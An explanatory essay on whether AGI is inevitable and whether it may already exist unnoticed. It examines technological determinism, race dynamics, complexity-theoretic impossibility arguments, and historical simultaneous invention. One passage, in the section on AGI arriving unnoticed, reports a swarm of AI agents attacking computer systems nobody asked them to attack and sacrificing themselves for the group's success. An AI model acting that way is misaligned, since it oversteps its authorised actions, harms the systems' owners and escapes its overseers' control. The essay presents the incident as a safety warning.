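# Whether AGI Is Inevitable, and Whether It May Already Have Arrived Unnoticed

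## What the two claims mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess. No definition of AGI is generally accepted, and this one leaves open how broad the range must be and which humans the AI must match.

Two claims about AGI recur in public debate. Some people say that competition between companies and between armed states makes its development unstoppable. Others say that AGI may already exist without anyone having recognised it. Each claim can be read in several ways, and evidence for one reading is often irrelevant to another.

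### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might upset the balance between military powers. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do such work. Gubrud also worried about a race in the same paper, expecting that fully automated military production would push roughly equal rivals to move first, or at least not to fall behind.

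The phrase did not catch on then. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel said in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that this title was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel wrote in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that Gubrud's earlier use came to light only some years later.

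The editors disliked the alternative term "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured, because it implied that existing systems were weak and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also had doubts about the new term, because no real intelligence is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and a co-author had collected more than 70 definitions of the word.

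Those doubts remained in September 2026, when Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Part of the trouble is that people conflate generality, the range of things a system can do, with performance, how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares mostly about range will date AGI years earlier than someone who also demands expert performance.

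### Four meanings of "inevitable"

In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy asked LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI risk, whether people could simply decide not to build AGI or ASI. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.) One commenter granted that people could, in theory, collectively decide against it, and compared this to collectively deciding not to have wars. "Inevitable" can mean at least four things, and the commenter accepted inevitability in some of these senses but rejected it in another.

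In its weakest sense, the claim that AGI is inevitable means only that AGI is physically possible. That doesn't imply anyone will build it. A pyramid twice as tall as the Great Pyramid is also physically possible, but nobody has built one.

A stronger meaning is that AGI will probably come eventually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a general principle of this kind. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. That condition is important, as is the fact that the hypothesis gives no date. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, complains that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, including human extinction, and that people slide from "this will happen one day" to "so we may as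 well build it now". The second claim does not follow from the first.

Adding a date gives a third meaning. Borretti suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that people must say whether AGI is bound to come within five years or within fifty. The philosopher David Chalmers dated his forecast in *The Singularity* (2010), putting the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half and saying he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Events can prove a dated claim wrong, but they can hardly disprove a claim that AGI will come "eventually". Policy can also make a dated claim false just by slowing AI development.

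In its strongest sense, "AGI is inevitable" means that AGI will come whatever people choose. The clearest defence of this unconditional inevitability comes from Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs and so has a stake in the answer. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. This is a form of technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

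As worded, the concession about delay sets no limit on how long a ban might hold. A two-year ban and a two-century ban would both count as mere delay, even though people living under the longer one would see little practical difference between delay and prevention. No ban of any length could therefore disprove the claim that AGI is inevitable.

### Conditional and unconditional inevitability

Conditional inevitability is the more modest claim that AGI will come unless people deliberately and durably stop its development. Chalmers's argument has this form. It concludes that human-level AI will arrive "absent defeaters", which include active prevention, a loss of interest, and disasters such as nuclear war. Chalmers limits defeaters to whatever keeps people or machines from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. If the term covered anything that keeps advanced AI from arriving,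 the conclusion would be nearly empty, since it would mean only that AI will arrive unless something prevents it. Chalmers also thought that nothing internal to AI research could rule defeaters out. Their likelihood depends on politics, war and human motives.

The history of the telephone shows why evidence for the conditional claim does not support the unconditional one. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of a coming invention, for nearly the same device. Barnett and colleagues use this and similar cases to argue that inventions appear soon after they become possible, regardless of who makes them.

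The telephone case does support part of that. If Bell had given up in 1875, Gray would very probably have given the world the telephone anyway. But nobody was trying to stop Gray. The case shows what happens when one inventor drops out and everyone else remains free to carry on. It doesn't show what would have happened if governments had agreed to forbid telephones and enforced the agreement. That question requires cases in which somebody powerful did try to hold a technology back. Barnett and colleagues offer some, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and these have to be judged separately from the telephone.

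There is also a position between the two that is easy to take for the unconditional claim: people could stop AGI, but they won't. Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose AGI is 99 per cent likely if nobody makes a serious attempt to stop it, and 40 per cent likely if governments do. If the chance of a serious attempt is only 5 per cent, the overall probability is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.96.

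The 96 per cent figure comes almost entirely from a guess about what people would decide, so it doesn't show that AGI is inevitable. If the chance of a serious attempt to stop AGI rises to 50 per cent and nothing else changes, the figure falls to about 70 per cent. Someone who holds the unconditional view has to defend a number much higher than 40 per cent for the chance that AGI arrives even if governments try to stop it.

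### The argument in four premises

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made most of the case for inevitability in one paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that building the technology takes little more than data and computing power, and that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. Amodei could not see how to persuade them to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any real means of enforcement.

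Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People can build AGI.
2. When people can build something and it pays, someone builds it.
3. Rivals cannot afford to abstain.
4. No one can enforce a stop.

Therefore someone will build AGI.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the second premise as a slogan in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." Garrison Lovely quotes the line in Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* and argues the opposite. Altman's slogan is bolder than the premise because it omits the condition that a technology must benefit whoever builds it. Barnett and colleagues are more careful, and limit their rule to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They accept that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive edge.

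The second premise is at best a strong tendency, so AGI could be an exception even if it would be profitable. The last two premises are meant to explain why it will not be. They claim that rivals cannot risk abstaining, which rules out voluntary restraint, and that no one can enforce a stop, which rules out compulsion. Without them, the argument supports only conditional inevitability.

One of the replies to Amy shows how much a successful stop would require. Everyone able to build AGI must either choose not to or be prevented, because a single capable holdout is enough to defeat the effort. Prevention needs rules backed by monitoring and force. The difficulty depends on how many actors could build AGI, and Borretti thinks there are very few: in effect two leading companies, both in one city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and only two countries in the race at all.

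The two premises about stopping also support each other. A government may find restraint too risky because it expects its rivals to continue. If it could verify that they had stopped, restraint would be far less risky. Showing that enforcement is feasible would therefore weaken the third premise as well as the fourth.

Amodei's position changed during the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) calls for slowing the improvement of AI models, first through outside evaluators placed inside companies, then through coordination among democracies, and finally through attempted coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting, but the proposal is still hard to reconcile with Amodei's January verdict on "substantially slowing". It does not challenge the belief that powerful AI will come eventually, but it treats the date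 as something people can at least partly choose.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than about the machines themselves. The paper focuses on whether AGI would transform society, but its point also applies well to the second premise, since two people can agree on every fact about current models and still disagree about whether profitable inventions ever stay unbuilt.

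### Three ways to be here unnoticed

The claim that AGI has already arrived also needs dividing, because "unnoticed" covers three quite different situations.

One way AGI could arrive unnoticed is that a system that qualifies is in public use, but people do not agree that it qualifies. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) predicted that without effective regulation, a messy run of small improvements would progressively blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. Gubrud had made a related prediction in 1997, that AI would develop through varied and unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence, so there might never be a day when a machine was level with a person. More facts about the system may not end such a disagreement, because the parties have to settle what they mean by AGI. OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived ran into this problem.

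A second possibility is that a qualifying system exists and its owner has not disclosed it. This is a question of fact that an inspection could settle, though arranging one might be difficult. It is easy to imagine why an owner would hide such a system. Gubrud, writing about arms build-ups in general, noted that a weaker power might start in secret to gain an early lead. But a motive is not evidence that anyone has done this, and failure to find the system cannot disprove the claim, because secrecy would explain the failure. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore offer positive evidence, such as results that no known system could produce.

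The remaining possibility is that no single system qualifies but many together do. Musser notes that language models can already call on other software to fill in their weak spots, so the combination can do more than the model alone. Models can also work in groups. In the September essay Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents behaved like a devoted collective, attacking computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and in some cases sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. Amodei offers this as a warning about safety and does not call the swarm an AGI. The incident does show that agents can pursue a shared goal that no test of one agent would reveal. To find out whether such a group could match humans across the broad range of cognitive tasks, one would have to test the group itself.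 One would also have to decide what counts as a single system, which is not obvious, because humans also rely on groups for work such as running a hospital.

### How the claims interact

If AGI already exists under some definition, it is too late to prevent it under that definition, so its inevitability is settled in practice. That doesn't show it was ever unavoidable, since people could have stopped many things that happened. The remaining question is whether stronger systems are inevitable. In Chalmers's terms, "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step up needs its own argument, and Chalmers attached the proviso "absent defeaters" to every one.

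Much of the dispute is now about superintelligence. Borretti's main target is the belief that superintelligence is inevitable, and *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology's self-appointed prophets for spreading the same belief. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who thinks AGI arrived with language models, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. This makes it easy to argue, wrongly, that because AGI is here by a low standard, nothing could have stopped it, and so nothing can stop a system that meets a much higher standard. The four premises have to be argued again for superintelligence. It may be harder to build, and Borretti denies that building it would be worthwhile, because humans would not collect the benefits. Rivals who came to share that fear would also have a reason not to build it that they lacked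 when the prize was a better chatbot.

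## Whether AGI can be built, and whether inventions arrive whatever people choose

The case for inevitability begins with the premises that people can build AGI and that someone always builds what is possible and profitable. The first is a question for physics and computer science, while the second depends on historical evidence, which is much harder to interpret.

### The argument from brains

The usual argument that AGI is possible is that the human brain is a physical object and produces general intelligence. A machine should be able to do the same unless living tissue has some power that no other material could have.

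A more exact version relies on a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set the argument out in three steps before rejecting it. First, the brain is a finite physical system. Second, its state changes according to physical laws, which in quantum mechanics are expressed as an equation that gives later states from earlier ones. Third, by Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate any such system to any desired precision. A computer could therefore simulate a brain.

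Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they accept that the mind is physical, but they correctly object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also point out that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody can measure all that.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever simulate a brain particle by particle, but it gives little reason to doubt that AGI can be built. The simulation argument is meant to show that no law of nature rules out AGI, and engineers can look for something far simpler that performs as well. Gubrud's 1997 definition already required only performance, not resemblance to a brain.

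Landgrebe and Smith have a further argument, which would count against the simpler machines too. They say that human beings and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour is non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate non-ergodic behaviour with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over a large crowd, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But the typical growth factor for one person who keeps playing is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, a loss of about 5 per cent a round, and that person will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. Someone who knew only the crowd's average would badly misjudge what happens to a single player.

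Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a similar weakness. A model that does well on past data is guaranteed to do well on future data only if those data follow the same distribution, and in human affairs they never quite do. They conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

This argument seems to rule out human intelligence too. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond suitably to new situations without preparation, which is what they call intelligence. Yet a brain also has only its own past and its ancestors' to learn from, and it contains no complete mathematical model of the world. If one physical system can manage without such a model, the lack of one does not prove that every machine will fail. Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify something brains do that no machine could do, and that is difficult for materialists.

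### A proof that learning to behave like a human is intractable

The most precise objection to AGI is that a program for it could exist and still take longer to find than the universe will last. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program for it exists. But they offer a mathematical proof that engineers could not find such a program through machine learning in any realistic time.

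Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. For an intractable problem, the time grows faster than any such power, for example as 2ⁿ. Even when n is only 100, n³ is one million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take a thousandth of a second to perform n³ steps and about 40 trillion years to perform 2ⁿ.

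The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. She must find a program A, small enough to fit in a given amount of memory, such that

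Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s, so |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance that a random guess is right. The length of the situation's description is n, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n. If people might show any of 10 behaviours in a situation, out of 1,000 possible ones, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to do slightly better.

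This bar is deliberately very low. Dr. Ingenia also gets perfect data, can use any learning method, present or future, and is promised that a suitable program exists. She does not have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove the result by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and is promised that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. They rely on Shuichi Hirahara's earlier result that this problem is intractable.

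Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the samples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, she would know that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, she would conclude that there is none. Repeating the procedure a few times would make mistakes rare. She would then have a fast solution to a problem that has none, so her method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

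They conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that the impressive systems already in use are "decoys" that rigorous tests will expose. They add that nobody is entitled to call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure for finding it, which, according to the theorem, no one can have.

### What is wrong with the proof

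But D changes meaning partway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, Dr. Ingenia's method has to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, where D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method might work on human behaviour and fail on these other distributions. Such a method would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, but computer scientists have known this in broad terms since the 1980s.

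Guerzhoy shows how serious the gap is by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image recognition. The proof uses no fact about people, so the mathematics does not change, and one can "prove" that computers cannot feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although they learned to do so years ago. One can also substitute the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

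Such tasks are learnable because they have structure. Photographs have regularities that random dots lack, and a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. Learning methods also have inductive biases, built-in leanings towards some patterns over others. Those of convolutional neural networks, for example, suit natural images. To repair the theorem, someone would have to do two things nobody has done, which are to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and to show that no feasible learning method has biases that suit it.

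Guerzhoy argues that restricting the proof to the hardest things people do would show little about whether human behaviour in general is learnable. For example, people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. But he says that any learner will fail on data chosen to defeat it. The problem may also become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps that a person writes down.

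*10 quick takes about AGI* makes a more general point. When a problem is intractable, no method solves every instance of it quickly. But a particular instance, such as human behaviour, may still be solvable by approximation or by using some regularity it happens to have, and sometimes people can avoid the problem altogether.

Guerzhoy's objection shows that the theorem does not establish its conclusion about AGI. Guerzhoy acknowledges that the objection does not show that learning human behaviour is tractable. Someone might still find a valid proof that it is intractable.

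Even a repaired theorem would rule out less than van Rooij and colleagues suggest. It would apply only to programs that learn to imitate people from samples of what they do. A chess program that plays better than any human will often choose moves no human would consider, so it could fail the test for human-likeness because it plays too well. AGI does not have to do cognitive tasks the way humans do. It does not have to learn them from human examples alone either, since a system can also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

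### How much the evidence for possibility supports

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is an intractable task, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or P = NP, contrary to the standard assumption behind proofs of intractability. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt that assumption than to believe that such an unlikely event happened. Many people who argue from evolution would simply deny that the task is intractable.

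However, evolution is a poor guide to how quickly engineers could do the same. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* objects to a similar inference about proteins because evolution took billions of years and tested variations in an astronomical number of organisms at once. Evolution's success shows that general intelligence can be reached, but not that a company could reach it in ten years.

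Guerzhoy also sorts the well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke, and finds that a surprising number concern learnability. One reason is that mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, which makes it difficult to argue that networks could not represent an intelligent program. But as Landgrebe and Smith point out, those theorems do not show that training on finite data will ever find the right network.

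Brains are strong evidence that people can, in principle, build AGI, and the formal arguments against this possibility fail. Whether present methods will produce it, and when, is an empirical question that no theorem has settled.

### From possible to actual

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most general attempt to show that AGI will be built if it is possible. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, unless research effectively ceases. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so AGI would satisfy it even if the technology were unrelated to today's language models.

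The conjecture depends on the yearly chance of invention not falling too quickly. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone develops a certain technology, the chance that it has appeared is about 63 per cent after a century and more than 99 per cent after five centuries. Any constant chance, however small, leads to near-certainty in the end. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every 25 years, because a prohibition becomes better enforced or people lose interest, the chance that the technology ever appears is only about 30 per cent.

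The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance to a technology can grow stronger with time. Bostrom's conjecture makes an exception only for a general end to development, so it implies that people cannot hold back one important capability forever while continuing to research everything else. That may be right, but it is an assumption about politics as much as about technology.

The condition that technological development continues is also less secure than it looks. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Had he acted differently, a nuclear war might have followed and interrupted research for a very long time. One person's judgement can therefore determine whether technological development continues, even if it does not determine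 the general direction of that development.

### The case from the tech tree

Barnett and colleagues give the fullest historical argument that inventions arrive whatever people choose. They picture technology as a tree, like the ones in strategy games, in which each invention becomes available once people have made the earlier ones it depends on. For example, nobody can build a telescope before someone has learned to grind lenses. On their account, people discover this tree and have little say in its shape.

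Their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the electrolytic process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in the spring of 1937. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers on the same day, and the patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation.

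Barnett and colleagues also cite societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Both nevertheless had irrigated agriculture, cities with rectangular street grids, money, the concept of zero, monumental stone buildings, and a monarch served by nobles and tax-collecting bureaucrats. They compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as octopuses, which evolved separately but are remarkably alike.

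Finally, they apply the pattern to AI. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, that the computing power needed to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after this last prerequisite was met.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Simultaneous invention is common. In the 1920s the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas catalogued parallel discoveries and inventions made between 1420 and 1901. Kelly (2010) quotes their findings that five people claimed to have invented the steamboat and at least six claimed to have thought of the electric railway independently. Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* mentions a history of Edison's light bulb that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs.

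It is less clear what these coincidences imply. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable, "given the railroad and electric motors". That concerns the last step, after people had already built railways and motors and wanted better trains. Most of the inventors also shared a scientific literature. Hall and Héroult did not know of each other's work, but they could both read the same chemistry. Their case shows that two people with similar knowledge and a similar goal may well find the same answer, which is a much weaker claim than that any society would have found it.

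There is also a selection problem. A catalogue of inventions contains only inventions that somebody made. The ones that nobody made leave no record, so they cannot appear in it as counterexamples. A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that inventors work independently and that in a given period each possible invention has, on average, one successful inventor, with luck deciding which inventions get more and which get none. The standard formula for such cases, the Poisson distribution, gives these results:

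| Successful inventors per possible invention, on average | Inventions that nobody makes | Share of the inventions made that have two or more inventors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

In the first row, more than a third of the possible inventions never appeared. Of those that did, 42 per cent had several inventors, and a historian who saw that figure might well conclude that inventions are bound to happen. In the second row, almost all the possible inventions appeared. The rate of simultaneous invention therefore has to be very high before it is real evidence that people found most of what was within reach.

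Even then, the model wrongly treats all possible inventions as equally attractive. Plenty of people wanted steamboats and electric light, but an invention that hardly anyone looked for would have an average close to zero and would be missing from the historian's list, however many famous inventions had several inventors. The record is also misleading in the other direction, because people stop looking for a discovery once someone else publishes it. Many inventions with one recorded inventor would otherwise have had another a few years later. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out.

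The model also helps to show why simultaneous invention is evidence that no single inventor matters very much, but not that society has no choice. If an invention has three likely inventors and one gives up, it will probably still arrive, as the telephone would have without Bell. But a law, a change of taste or the withdrawal of funding can affect all the inventors at once and lower the average for everybody.

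The timing of GPT-4 has the same limitation, since it is a single case chosen from among the technologies that arrived quickly. The computing power also depended on companies deciding to buy the chips and governments deciding not to stop them. The example does support conditional inevitability, meaning that when several well-funded groups want a technology and nobody stops them, they soon build it.

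AGI also requires far more money than the telephone, which a nineteenth-century inventor could develop in a workshop. If Borretti is right that there are in effect two leading AI companies, each spending hundreds of billions of dollars, there are few independent attempts, and all of them depend on investors and governments that can change their minds. This makes AGI easier to delay than most of the inventions in Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue, at least while it stays so expensive.

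### Replaying history

A better test would be to rerun history and see what changed. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed this as a thought experiment about evolution, and believed that a small early difference would lead to radically different life. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology. This is a question of path dependence, or how much the starting point determines the outcome.

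Clancy reviews research on innovation and first makes a case for strong path dependence. New technologies are largely combinations of older ones, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 components from only 100. Inventors explore these combinations haphazardly and incompletely. Some of the ideas they find get an early lead, often by accident, and keep it because success attracts more money and users. Small-scale versions of rerunning history also show path dependence that is at least big enough to notice.

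Clancy then gives reasons not to go as far as Gould. The space of possible technologies may be huge but the useful part of it small. Nature's regularities are the same for everyone, and people can probably discover them by many paths. Human inventors, unlike evolution, can also look ahead. Clancy concludes that major technological paradigms will tend to appear eventually, but that their timing, sequence and details remain open to influence. The argument assumes a society where technological improvement is already the rule, which Clancy calls "hardly a given".

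Barnett and colleagues hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way. Clancy accepts something like the first part of this view but rejects much of the rest. The difference matters a lot for AGI. Barnett and colleagues present their argument as a reason to think that society cannot choose AI tools that assist workers over AI agents that replace them. If people can influence the order and details of technologies, even someone who expects AGI eventually can hope to affect which kinds of AI come first and how much time passes between them.

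The history of separate societies also appears less uniform when examined closely. Spain and the Aztec empire had much in common, but only Spain had ocean-going ships, and this decided which of them reached the other's coast. Maas's *No True Scotland*, part of a series on technological contingency and AI, describes societies that took unusual paths. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing. Navigators in the Marshall Islands, in the western Pacific, made charts from sticks. The Khitan had a dual system of government.

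Determinists may answer that such societies do not count because they were not truly technological civilisations. Maas replies that this risks arguing in a circle. If "civilisation" means a society with writing, stone monuments and a standing army, then all civilisations will have converged on these things by definition. Determinists could instead count only the societies that led towards the industrial revolution. But historians disagree about what caused it, proposing causes such as cheap coal, the printing press and a culture of improvement, so it would still be unclear which societies to count.

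The surviving evidence is also biased towards certain kinds of achievement. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were between 400 and 700 feet tall, far taller than nearly everything in Rome. Lightning set them on fire, and nothing remains. Stone lasts better than wood, and written records last better than spoken ones, so the best-known societies are likely to resemble one another more than past societies did in general.

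These cases count against the claim that every society follows the same path, but less strongly against Bostrom's conjecture. Stick charts and paper charts both help sailors find land, so a determinist can say that the same capability appeared in both places by different methods. Cahokia is a better counterexample, because it apparently did without a capability that Barnett and colleagues treat as a regular product of civilisation. But Cahokia was only one society over a limited time, and the conjecture allows unlimited time. Maas also grants that we can probably learn more about modern technology from recent societies, which are more like our own, than from remote ones.

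A technology can arrive when expected and still have quite different effects in different places. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg did in Europe, but it spread much faster in Europe. Chinese writing requires thousands of characters, which made the type laborious to produce, whereas a European printer needed only a few dozen letters. The invention of movable type in China did not guarantee its widespread use there, which depended on whether printers found it worth the trouble.

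## Commercial and military pressure to develop AGI

Chinese printers could ignore movable type because carved woodblocks served them well and nobody was using the new method to drive them out of business. The third premise of the argument for inevitability is that people will not be free to ignore AGI in the same way. If some companies or countries develop it, the rest will have to develop it too or lose their customers, their wealth or even their independence.

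### How competition narrows people's choices

In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a theory of this pressure called military–economic adaptationism. He wanted to explain why scholars disagree about who controls technology. Those who study an invention up close find competing ideas, dead ends and choices that could have gone differently, while those who study technology over centuries find trends, such as faster transport and taller buildings, that continue whatever anyone intends. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compared this to the study of water, where wind and thrown stones cause ripples, the moon causes tides, and the two explanations are compatible.

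The theory starts from the fact that groups adopt different technologies, for reasons of politics, religion, taste or luck. Some of these technologies make their adopters richer or stronger. The stronger groups then take markets, resources or territory from the others, who must copy them or decline. Each group still makes its own choices, but fewer and fewer ways of living survive. Dafoe answers the old objection that technology only opens a door by saying that competition "forces us through".

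Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, the government brought gunmakers under central control and, on his account, paid them not to make guns until they forgot how. (Many historians think this goes too far, since Japan kept a large stock of guns, but gun development did stagnate.) The sea made Japan hard to invade, so the policy lasted for more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to come back with more ships. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could from Western industry.

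Most cases are less clear, because people usually give way before anyone attacks them. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" for this. An aircraft designer can use a wind tunnel to find out which wings would fail, instead of building a hundred planes and seeing which ones crash. Similarly, a government can imagine losing a war and change course without fighting one. No company has yet gone bankrupt and no country has lost a war for lack of AGI, so the pressure to develop it has so far come from executives' and officials' expectations, which could be wrong.

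### Whether AI meets Dafoe's conditions

Dafoe's theory applies best over long periods, on a large scale and where competition is intense, and he does not claim that competition always decides the outcome. A simple calculation shows why time matters. If countries with a tenth of the world's output adopted a technology that let them grow by 3 per cent a year, while the rest grew by 1 per cent, their share would rise to only 12 per cent after ten years and 44 per cent after a century. A country could therefore refuse such a technology for several generations before it was in serious trouble.

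AGI might shorten this greatly. Some leaders of AI companies expect it to raise economic growth to between 10 and 20 per cent a year, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security. If the adopters grew by 15 per cent a year and everyone else by 2 per cent, the adopters' share would rise from 10 to 27 per cent in ten years and to 55 per cent in twenty. But according to the same paper, economists tend to be more cautious, because building chips and data centres takes time and businesses adopt new technology slowly. How long a country could safely abstain therefore depends on a forecast about AGI's effects that nobody can yet check.

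The condition of large scale is harder to meet. Selection works reliably when there are many competitors, because one group's unusual choice makes little difference to the total. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, most of them in two countries, so an unusual choice by one or two of them could change the outcome for everybody. Dafoe's own career is a small piece of evidence for this. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly because, at pivotal moments in history, much depends on the ideas and character of the few people in the room, so he evidently doesn't think competition has settled how AGI will go.

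Competition between AI companies is intense, but military rivalry between states has declined a lot in the modern era, as Dafoe accepts. He adds, correctly, that the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics in almost every country. However, this fear leaves a country more room to debate its response than Perry's cannon left Japan.

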